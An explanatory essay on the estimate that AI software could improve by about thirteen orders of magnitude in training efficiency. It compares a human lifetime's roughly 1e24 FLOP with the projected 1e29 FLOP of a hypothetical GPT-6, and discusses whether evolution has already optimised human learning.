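# How much more efficiently humans learn than machines, and whether evolution limits how far machines can go

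## What the gap measures and how thirteen orders of magnitude arise

The learning efficiency of a person or a machine is how much ability it gains from a given amount of computation or experience. AI systems have generally needed far more of both than people do to reach comparable skill, and forecasters use that gap to estimate how much AI software could improve before reaching its limits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies long-term AI strategy, first put the total room for software improvement at about thirteen orders of magnitude, with five needed to match human learning and eight more beyond it. Critics objected that evolution has been improving human learning for a very long time, so much less than eight can be left. Defenders answered that evolution has not made human learning as efficient as it could be.

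An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Multiplying factors adds their OOMs, so five OOMs (a factor of 100,000) and eight OOMs (100 million) together make thirteen, a factor of ten trillion. The unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a rate. A chip that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for ten seconds performs 1e16 FLOP, where 1e16 means a 1 followed by sixteen zeros. Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so any FLOP figure for a person is an estimate of how much chip computation would do the same work.

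### Computation, data and energy

People who say that humans learn "more efficiently" than machines may mean any of three things. Training efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how few examples it needs. Energy efficiency is how much computation the hardware does per joule.

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model four times, each time to the same score on the same test. The numbers are invented, except that the ordinary chip does 1e13 FLOP per joule. That is roughly the figure for current hardware in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the research note that the thirteen orders of magnitude come from.

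| Training run | Text | Computation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 billion words | 1e20 FLOP | 10 million joules |
| Less text, each word studied 100 times as much | 10 million words | 1e20 FLOP | 10 million joules |
| Better algorithm | 1 billion words | 1e19 FLOP | 1 million joules |
| Better chip | 1 billion words | 1e20 FLOP | 1 million joules |

Cutting the text to 10 million words improves data efficiency by two OOMs but leaves training efficiency unchanged, because the model does as much arithmetic as before. The better algorithm improves training efficiency by one OOM, and it uses less energy only because it does less arithmetic. The better chip cuts energy use by the same amount without improving the learner.

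Effective compute measures software and hardware gains on one scale by multiplying physical computation by the gains from better software. If a laboratory uses 1e20 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 1e21 FLOP with its old algorithm, its effective compute is 1e21 FLOP. It could have reached the same figure with its old algorithm by buying ten times as many chips.

Forethought estimates separately how far each route to more effective compute could go before it meets physical limits. Software could gain about 12 orders of magnitude on the current figures, better chips about 6, and the production of more chips about 5, if the energy comes from sunlight that falls on the Earth. The thirteen (now twelve) orders of magnitude are for software alone, so they don't include the brain's low power consumption. Energy efficiency is counted under chips, where it could rise from today's 1e13 FLOP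 per joule to about 3e19, a ceiling that follows from Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Data efficiency is not a separate item, so the small number of words a child hears affects the estimate only to the extent that better data would save computation.

### The two legs of the estimate

Forethought starts by comparing a person with a machine that did not yet exist. For the person, it uses a lifetime learning compute of 1e24 FLOP. This is the computation a person's brain does while they grow up and learn, calculated by multiplying an estimate of the brain's rate by a length of time. For the machine, it uses 1e29 FLOP, the projected training compute of "GPT-6". In March 2025 that name stood for a hypothetical model two generations after GPT-4, and Forethought reached the figure by assuming that the relative jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would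 match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Dividing 1e29 by 1e24 gives 1e5, or five orders of magnitude.

A ratio of two amounts of computation is a ratio of training efficiencies only if both learners end up equally able. The research note assumes that each GPT-6 computation is as useful as a human one, but acknowledges that the truth could lie on either side. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the first leg at five OOMs on the condition that AI at the level of top humans first takes 1e29 FLOP to train. The first leg would be three OOMs if training took 1e27 FLOP and seven if it took 1e31. The total would change by the same amount, because the far end of the scale is fixed.

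The far end is what forecasters call effective limits, the point past which software cannot get more ability out of the same computation. Forethought places this point above the human level. It argues that people learn from poor data with little focused study, and that the brain evolved through blind search under biological constraints. To estimate how far above, it relies on separate work by Davidson and Houlden, who put the limit 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above the brain. Adding five to that range gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

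The version of the paper posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI risk, gives about 13 OOMs in its summary, and one of the authors broke the figure down there as 5 plus 8. Forethought's current web page gives about 12, made up of 5 plus roughly 7. The difference of one OOM, a factor of ten, is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. The ends of the 9-to-15 range are a factor of a million apart, and the authors call the research note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also count only training efficiency, and expect other kinds of software gain to push the total up somewhat. Thirteen is still the natural label for the dispute, because it is the number that critics and defenders argued over.

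The gap between humans and machines is five orders of magnitude. Thirteen is the distance from a projected AI system to the effective limits of software, with human learning in between. To learn roughly what a capable adult knows, the projected system would need 1e29 FLOP, a human needs 1e24, and a system at the limit would need 1e16 (or 1e17 if the full distance is twelve orders of magnitude).

The argument that evolution has already optimised human learning therefore applies only to the second leg. Even if selection had made the brain the best possible learner, the ratio of 1e29 to 1e24 would be the same, and machines would still have five OOMs to gain. The two legs also rest on different kinds of evidence. Brains exist, so if the conversion into FLOP is right, something already learns with 1e24 FLOP. Nobody has observed a general learner that does the same with 1e20, let alone 1e16, so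 the case for the second leg has to combine reasons why such a learner should be possible.

### The exchange of 2025

The dispute over the second leg took place largely in the comments under the LessWrong post. One reader agreed with most of the paper but found thirteen OOMs implausible, because evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years of human learning, when a child builds its basic model of the world. An author of the paper granted that the number sounds like a lot, but replied that a rough tally of the possible gains over the brain had easily passed eight OOMs and that the question was about ultimate physical limits. Another commenter, Noosphere89, accepted that evolution has probably optimised human learning, but denied that this yields an upper bound tighter than thirteen OOMs, because humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, the state in which selection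 has no further improvement to make in a trait under present conditions. The first reader then proposed that learning is mostly in equilibrium during the first year or two and far from it around age ten. By then the two sides agreed that evolution had done a lot of optimising, but disagreed about which parts of learning it had reached and how much of what a person learns falls into those parts.

### Downward and upward gains

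A software improvement can produce two kinds of gain. A downward gain is reaching the same ability with less computation. An upward gain is reaching more ability with the same computation, and forecasters measure it by how much extra computation the old methods would have needed. Suppose a laboratory used to need 1e29 FLOP to produce a model. If it can now produce an equally good one with 1e28, it has made a downward gain of one order of magnitude (OOM). If it keeps using 1e29 and gets a model that would have needed 1e30 under the old methods, it has made an upward gain of one OOM.

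The two readings are nearly equivalent for small improvements but differ greatly across thirteen OOMs. If the estimate is entirely a downward gain, a machine could learn what a capable adult knows with 1e16 FLOP, one hundred-millionth of the human figure. That is about ten seconds of a brain's work, if the 1e24 FLOP covers thirty years. If the estimate is entirely an upward gain, 1e29 FLOP under perfect software would yield what 1e42 FLOP would yield under the methods of the projected GPT-6. The upward version is harder to picture and to refute, because nobody knows what a 1e42 FLOP training run would produce. Someone who finds ten seconds absurdly short has a reason to doubt eight further OOMs of downward gain, but not yet a reason to doubt eight further OOMs of upward gain.

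The two can also differ because many algorithmic advances save a factor of compute that depends on the size of the problem. Replacing an algorithm whose compute grows with the square of the problem's size with one whose compute grows in proportion to it saves a factor of about a thousand on a problem of size one thousand and about a million on a problem of size one million. The number of OOMs saved therefore depends on the problems people use the algorithm for. Any single estimate of how much software can still improve averages over some mix of problems, and that mix will change as AI systems take on larger ones.

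Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, faces the same difficulty in defining what it means for software to "double". In the simplest sense, software doubles when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI. But better software also makes each copy more capable, and Davidson acknowledges that converting that gain into an equivalent number of copies requires some speculative assumptions.

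### Why forecasters want the number

The estimate matters most to people forecasting a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software while the hardware stays fixed. The scenario starts once AI systems can fully automate AI research (forecasters call such systems ASARA, for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). From then on, better software makes better AI researchers, which make better software. The returns to software R&D, written r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

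The distance to the limits matters because r falls to zero there, when no improvements are left to find. In one of his estimates, Davidson assumes that r falls by an equal amount with each OOM of progress until it reaches zero. For a given starting value, a more distant limit means a slower fall, so r stays above 1 for longer. This is why Forethought expects a higher ceiling to bring both more total progress and a faster top speed. The relevant distance is the one that remains when the loop begins, so any software progress that human researchers make between the projected GPT-6 and that point must be subtracted from the total.

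If the critics were right and the second leg were removed, five of the twelve OOMs would remain. Forethought treats three OOMs of effective compute as one "GPT-sized" jump, comparable to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the total would fall from four jumps to fewer than two. Five OOMs would lie between two of the paper's scenarios. In the "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion slows down after about three OOMs, and further progress has to wait for better and more numerous chips. In the "rapid" scenario, the explosion runs for six or more OOMs within months.

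Even five OOMs would be a great deal if other forecasters are right about what more effective compute achieves. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that around the point of full automation a developer could run 20,000 copies of an AI researcher at fifty times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. In its model, six more OOMs multiply the number of copies by a thousand and their speed by four, giving 20 million copies at two hundred times human speed, and also improve the quality of each copy. If those guesses are right, proof that evolution had perfected human learning would lower the limit on a software explosion but would not rule one out.

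## Counting the computation in a human lifetime

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimates that a brain doing the work of about 1e15 FLOP/s for about 1e9 seconds performs 1e24 FLOP. A billion seconds is about 32 years, which she takes as the time an intelligent person needs to get from infancy to peak productivity. The length of time is fairly secure, but the brain's rate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The calculation also assumes that learning starts at birth rather than with the first animals that had neurons.

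### How fast a brain computes

Cotra took the rate from a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, whose inputs he lists in a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, although a better design might need far fewer.

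Carlsmith puts the most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce the brain's abilities. Neurons send electrical spikes to other neurons through junctions called synapses. A brain has roughly 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks it most plausible that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes crossing synapses every second. A simple model uses about 1 FLOP per crossing, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. The total is then 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range across 1e11 neurons.

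Learning requires additional computation, because experience changes the synapses. Carlsmith thinks that this plausibly fits within the same range, partly because some of the processes involved are slow. He doubts that the brain's other ways of signalling, such as local electric fields and cells other than neurons, add much, since each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to performance than ordinary spikes. The range could still be too low or too high. One very detailed model of a single neuron could imply about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, while noise and redundancy among neurons suggest that modelling every one of them is unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing, although he concedes that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

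The functional method estimates the computation needed to do the job of a part of the brain that computers can already approximate, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's job takes 1e9 calculations per second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. The retina does more than that, and neural networks that predict its output need something like 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The brain is between 1e3 and 1e6 times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up by those factors gives a range of 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second from Moravec's estimate, and 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s from the neural networks.

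Carlsmith makes a second functional estimate from the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 FLOP per image, so it would need 1e10 FLOP/s to classify images as fast as a person who recognises ten a second. His middle case assumes that fully human performance takes 100 times as much compute, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 1e12 FLOP/s by those shares of the brain gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. His low and high cases widen the range to 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s. He describes the inputs as "very made-up" and treats the result only as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

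The limit method estimates a physical ceiling from the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit implies that an ideal computer with that power could perform at most about 7e21 standard FLOP/s, or about 1e21 if it used 8-bit numbers. This isn't a strict upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work by anything like standard FLOP, and in theory a computer can carry out a long computation while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that it is far lower.

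The communication method, which Carlsmith covers only briefly, infers the brain's computing power from how much information it can move around. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, loosely judged the brain's communication capacity to be no better than that of a V100, a graphics chip that performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts used a measure of how fast a computer can move through the links of a network, and estimated 2e13 to 6e14 links per second for the brain. It found that top supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

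Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the probability that a computer would need more than 1e21 below 10%. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low requirements. The 1e15 in the standard calculation is therefore the middle of his considered guess, rather than a measurement.

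### How the choice moves the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reaches a similar estimate with a shorter calculation. It counts 1e14 synapses, treats each firing as roughly one multiplication and addition, and assumes 1 to 100 firings per second. That gives 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s, or 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP in a billion seconds.

Epoch AI's estimate agrees with Carlsmith's partly by luck, since its firing rates are ten to a hundred times his. *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a column on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, puts the rate in the cortex at only about 0.1 spikes per second. With Carlsmith's rates, Epoch AI's method would have given 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reaches 1e15 by allowing for more synapses and more computation per spike.

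The table shows how different choices change the first step of the thirteen-OOM estimate, which compares the human total with the 1e29 FLOP of the projected GPT-6.

| Brain's rate | Years of learning | Human total | Gap to 1e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s (Carlsmith's mechanistic low end) | 30 | 1e22 FLOP | 7 OOMs |
| 1e14 FLOP/s (Epoch AI's low end) | 30 | 1e23 FLOP | 6 OOMs |
| 1e15 FLOP/s (standard) | 30 | 1e24 FLOP | 5 OOMs |
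| 1e15 FLOP/s | 18 | 6e23 FLOP | 5.2 OOMs |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 2 | 6e22 FLOP | 6.2 OOMs |
| 1e16 FLOP/s (Epoch AI's high end) | 30 | 1e25 FLOP | 4 OOMs |
| 1e17 FLOP/s (Carlsmith's mechanistic high end) | 30 | 1e26 FLOP | 3 OOMs |

Counting computation up to age 18 instead of 30 barely changes the answer. Counting only to age two changes it more, but a two-year-old doesn't know what an adult knows, so the comparison would no longer be between equally able learners. The brain's assumed rate of computation matters much more than the cutoff age. Across Carlsmith's mechanistic range alone, the projected machine would use three to seven OOMs more computation than a person, while at 1e21 FLOP/s the person would use ten times as much as the machine.

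Some researchers, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, think the brain does less useful computation than the usual estimates imply. A lower figure makes people look like better learners, which widens the first leg. It can also lead to double counting. Suppose the brain does the work of 1e15 FLOP/s, but 99% of it is redundant, so a well-designed copy would need only 1e13. A forecaster can lower the human total from 1e24 to 1e22 to exclude the redundancy, which adds two OOMs to the first leg. Or she can keep the total at 1e24 and count the redundancy as room for improvement beyond the brain, which puts the same two OOMs in the second leg. If she does both, the sum of the two legs is two OOMs too high.

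### If evolution was the training run

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, and someone could argue that this history was the real training run. Cotra's report estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She starts from several biological quantities, which she calls anchors. Her lifetime anchor is the 1e24 FLOP that a person's brain performs from birth to adulthood. Her evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first animals with neurons.

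She estimates the evolution anchor by multiplying a length of time by a rate. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which is about 1e16 seconds. For the rate, she assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she puts at 1e4 FLOP/s, and that about 1e21 such animals were alive at any one time. Together they would have performed 1e25 FLOP every second, and 1e41 FLOP over the whole period. The worms dominate the total because there are so many of them, not because of an odd assumption about their brains. Their combined rate is about the same as that of all the humans alive today (7 billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each is 7e24).

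The evolution anchor in Cotra's report is 1e41 FLOP, although *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives it as 1e45. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt converted the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation. They got an upper bound of 2e40 FLOP using the efficiency of the human body and 6e40 FLOP using that of the human brain, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt's report is a draft from a two-month project, but it gives some reason to think that 1e41 is not far too low.

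The choice between the two anchors matters more than everything in the table. If evolution counts as training, the human side of the ratio rises by 17 OOMs. The projected GPT-6 would then be 12 OOMs more efficient than people, and the first part of the estimate would disappear.

Counting only one lifetime is also debatable when the comparison is with top experts. Suppose that ten thousand children have to study Go for one to become a champion. The computation needed to produce a champion should perhaps include all ten thousand lifetimes, or 1e28 FLOP. But to measure how efficiently a brain can learn, we should count one lifetime, because the champion's own brain did only 1e24 FLOP.

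### Whether humans got lucky

Before Cotra, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. It started with about 1e19 insects, gave each as many neurons as a fruit fly (1e5), and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 1e25 neurons. Simulating these neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would need 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. Cotra's figure is a total rather than a rate, so to compare the two we multiply by the roughly 3e7 seconds in a year. This gives 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP, and Cotra's 1e41 falls towards the lower end.

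Engineers could presumably do better than simply replaying evolution. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the arms race between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they see no good way to estimate how many. They say it could be 5, 10 or 25.

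They also point out that the evolution of humans may be only weak evidence about how hard it is to produce intelligence. This matters because people who argue that AI is feasible often say that it can't be that hard if blind evolution managed it. But suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that one planet would still find that evolution had produced them, because no one on the other planets could ask the question. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

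How much it undermines the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Your chance of being in the first ten rooms is 100% if the coin landed heads but only 1% if it landed tails, so you should favour heads by 100 to 1. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. That favours tails by 100 to 1 before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

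SIA almost completely restores the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so our existence strongly suggests that it does. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some people will object to drawing such a confident conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The same reasoning would also make us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided we gave that an initial probability above zero.

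Under SSA, our own existence is almost no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, so the evidence has to come from abilities that evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use independently, and crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent. This counts against the idea that those abilities needed extraordinary luck. But the luck could have come earlier, in some feature of the nervous system that all these animals inherited, or later, in the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence. Shulman's slides on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list both possibilities, along with the simpler one that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.

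The possibility that intelligence is rare affects the evolution anchor but not the lifetime figure. If it is rare, 1e41 FLOP is what the search used on a planet where it succeeded, and repeating the search might take far more, so the evolution anchor would not be a safe upper bound. Luck may also explain why a brain that can learn with 1e24 FLOP exists, but it can't explain why that learning has worked in billions of people.

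### What the genome can hold

The main reason to leave evolution out of the human total is that very little information passes from one generation to the next. DNA has four possible bases, so each base pair carries 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is 750 megabytes. A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable strengths of its connections. Epoch AI treats the brain's 1e14 synapses as parameters and counts one byte for each, for a total of 100 terabytes. That is more than 100,000 times what the genome could hold, even if the whole genome described the brain.

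So a baby can't inherit a trained network the way a copy of an AI model can. Epoch AI concludes that the genome has room only for higher-level features, such as the brain's architecture, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts. This is the genome bottleneck argument. On this view, evolution searched for a good way to build and train a brain, and each child then carries out the training. Evolution's closest counterpart in AI is researchers' testing of architectures and learning rules. The 1e29 FLOP for the projected GPT-6 doesn't include the computation used in that research, so it is consistent to leave evolution out of the human total too.

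Cotra and Epoch AI give different sizes for the genome, but even the largest, 750 megabytes, is far too small to hold 1e14 connection strengths. Cotra uses that figure, which is the raw size of one copy of the genome at 2 bits per base pair (most cells carry two nearly identical copies). Epoch AI gives 400 megabytes for the same 3 billion base pairs, which would be about right at 1 bit per pair but is too low at 2. Epoch AI also gives 4 megabytes, which is how far one person's genome can be compressed if the computer already has the DNA that all humans share. That figure is wrong for this purpose because it leaves out the shared DNA, which contains the instructions for building a human brain.

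But a small genome can still give a baby a large head start, because a short rule about which kinds of cell connect to which can determine the wiring of millions of cells. The Transmitter, which calls this idea the "genomic bottleneck", says animals inherit compressed versions of evolution's solutions, which build circuits that can perform complex tasks by instinct. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with assumptions about faces, the structure of language, the edges of objects and basic physics.

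The size of the genome is also a poor measure of how much computation it took to find. The combination of a ten-digit lock fits in about four bytes, yet a thief who tries every possibility may need ten billion attempts. Similarly, 750 megabytes of DNA could contain the results of an enormous search. The bottleneck argument shows that evolution didn't train the brain's individual connections, but what evolution did contribute could still take a lot of computation to reproduce.

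Cotra's genome anchor estimates the computation needed to train a model that runs at about 1e16 FLOP/s but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The model learns from tasks lasting years, much as evolution selected among designs over whole lifetimes. Epoch AI's visual guide to her report gives the median estimate as about 1e33 FLOP, roughly midway between the lifetime and evolution anchors on a logarithmic scale. Cotra has doubts about this anchor, partly because the mouse genome is about the same size as ours. By the same logic, training a small model that picks up new video games quickly should have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020, but nobody had managed it, despite various attempts.

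She gives the genome and evolution anchors a probability of about 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She gives the lifetime anchor a low weight because she doubts that the methods of 2020 could learn as efficiently as a child, not because she distrusts the figure of 1e24 FLOP. If they could, she argues, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, since the largest training run of 2019 had used about 1e23 FLOP.

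Even when she assumes the lifetime anchor is right, she adds about three orders of magnitude to the estimate of 1e24 FLOP for a person. This allows for the shortcomings of current methods, including the extra learning a machine might need to make up for lacking a baby's inborn assumptions. Other accounts of her report therefore give the lifetime anchor as 1e27 FLOP, or as 1e28 after she rules out amounts of computation that companies had already tried. Both of these larger figures are forecasts of what a machine would need.

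## Counting the machine's computation and taking the ratio

Comparing a machine's training compute with the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime requires a machine as able as a person, and none yet matches people at everything. Epoch AI points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at outlining the cats in a photograph. Large language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them, which no person can do. Yet Epoch AI expects surgery, plumbing and car repair to be automated later than research or software engineering, because they require so much perception and dexterity. To get a single ratio, forecasters therefore have to estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine that does match people.

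### Two projected machines

Forethought has published two such projections. One is its estimate of the total room for software improvement, about 12 OOMs on the current figures. It uses the hypothetical GPT-6, with 1e29 FLOP and a gap of five OOMs. The other, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts from ASARA, the AI that can fully automate AI research. Davidson and Houlden define ASARA as AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that training it takes 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest AI company could manage by the end of the decade. 1e28 FLOP is 10,000 times the human total, a gap of four OOMs.

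Davidson and Houlden call this a toy calculation. They widen their estimate of the gap to between two and six OOMs because the training compute of ASARA and the brain's computation are both uncertain. Even this range may be too narrow, because Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate of the brain's rate, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, alone gives a gap of two to six OOMs if ASARA takes exactly 1e28 FLOP. Uncertainty about the 1e28 would widen the range further.

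The two projections also cover different abilities. ASARA only has to match AI researchers at their job, but a researcher's brain also used its 1e24 FLOP to learn to walk, recognise faces and cook dinner. If ASARA can't do such things, a machine that matched all of a researcher's abilities would presumably need more than 1e28 FLOP, and the gap would be wider than four OOMs.

### What a machine's FLOP is worth

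Both projections assume that the finished machine does as much work per FLOP as a brain does. If a model does an expert's job equally well and equally fast, but needs 1e16 FLOP/s where the expert's brain needs 1e15, the same hardware would do only a tenth as much work as the projections assume. The model and the expert would then not be equal in the way the ratio requires.

Davidson and Houlden justify the assumption from their definition of ASARA. They suppose that the company trains the system for about four months on hardware that performs 1e21 FLOP/s, then runs it on the same amount of hardware. If each copy needs the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s, the company can run the equivalent of a million people. To satisfy the definition, a company with 1,000 researchers must run 30 copies of each at 30 times the speed, which is equivalent to 900,000 people. The assumption is therefore consistent with the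 definition, but this is not evidence that 1e28 FLOP would be enough to train a system this good.

The simplest way to see the effect of an error is to count each factor of ten in the value of a machine's FLOP as one order of magnitude of training efficiency.

| Value of a machine's FLOP at run time | Gap for ASARA | Gap for the projected GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of a brain's | 6 OOMs | 7 OOMs |
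| One tenth | 5 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
| Equal | 4 OOMs | 5 OOMs |
| Ten times | 3 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| A hundred times | 2 OOMs | 3 OOMs |

This probably overstates the effect, because better training also makes each copy more capable. Elsewhere in their paper, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of copies. By that estimate, a threefold improvement in training efficiency would make up for a tenfold shortfall at run time. The gap for ASARA would grow from 4 OOMs to 4.5 if a machine's FLOP were worth a tenth of a brain's, and to 5 if it were worth a hundredth.

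AI companies also use extra training to make their models cheaper to run. A small model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less, and it needs less computation for each answer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, report that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data for their size as would be best if only training compute mattered. A company that cared only about learning efficiently could therefore reach the same performance with less training compute.

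### What existing systems used

The largest published estimates of training compute are far below both projections. The highest is about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month later, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took only 3.8e24 FLOP.

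| System | Training compute | Ratio to 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.8e24 FLOP | 0.6 OOMs |
| GPT-5 | about 1e26 FLOP | 2 OOMs |
| Grok 4 | about 5e26 FLOP | 2.7 OOMs |
| ASARA (projected) | 1e28 FLOP | 4 OOMs |
| "GPT-6" (projected in March 2025) | 1e29 FLOP | 5 OOMs |

No comparable estimates are public for the closed frontier models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. It shares a name with Forethought's hypothetical model, but that is no reason to think OpenAI used 1e29 FLOP.

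Even the published figures may be incomplete. They mostly reflect pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Companies then improve the model through post-training, for example by rewarding it for correct answers, but they publish little about how much computation this takes. *RL environments and RL for science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone.

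Grok 4 is better than people in some fields and worse in others, so its ratio of 2.7 OOMs doesn't mean that the gap between machines and people has shrunk to that size. Where Grok 4 is worse, a machine built with the same methods would presumably need more than 5e26 FLOP to match a person, so the gap in that field is more than 2.7 OOMs. Where it is better, less computation would have been enough to match a person, so the gap is smaller. It could even be negative, which would mean that the machine learns more efficiently than a person.

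Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion from the totals. Frontier systems use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's at everything, they would be superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. The gap of four or five OOMs is therefore a kind of average, and it varies widely from task to task.

### How fast software reduces the computation needed

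Researchers measure progress in training efficiency by how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same ability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early example, looked at programs that sort photographs into categories. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 each year.

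Estimates for language models are higher, but they disagree. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, separating the effect of larger training runs from that of better algorithms. It found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by roughly a factor of 3 per year. The method assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good software. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

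Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get about 6 times a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of ability, C, and assumed that it depends on training compute, F, as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much ability a model gains from more computation, and b is the quality of its software. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same ability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because models in the same generation share their algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the same ability took e^1.77, or about 6, times less computation each year.

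The result depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 models alone give 4 times a year, the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20, and the range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. The team can't explain why LLaMA 3.1 is so different and distrusts the estimate from those models.

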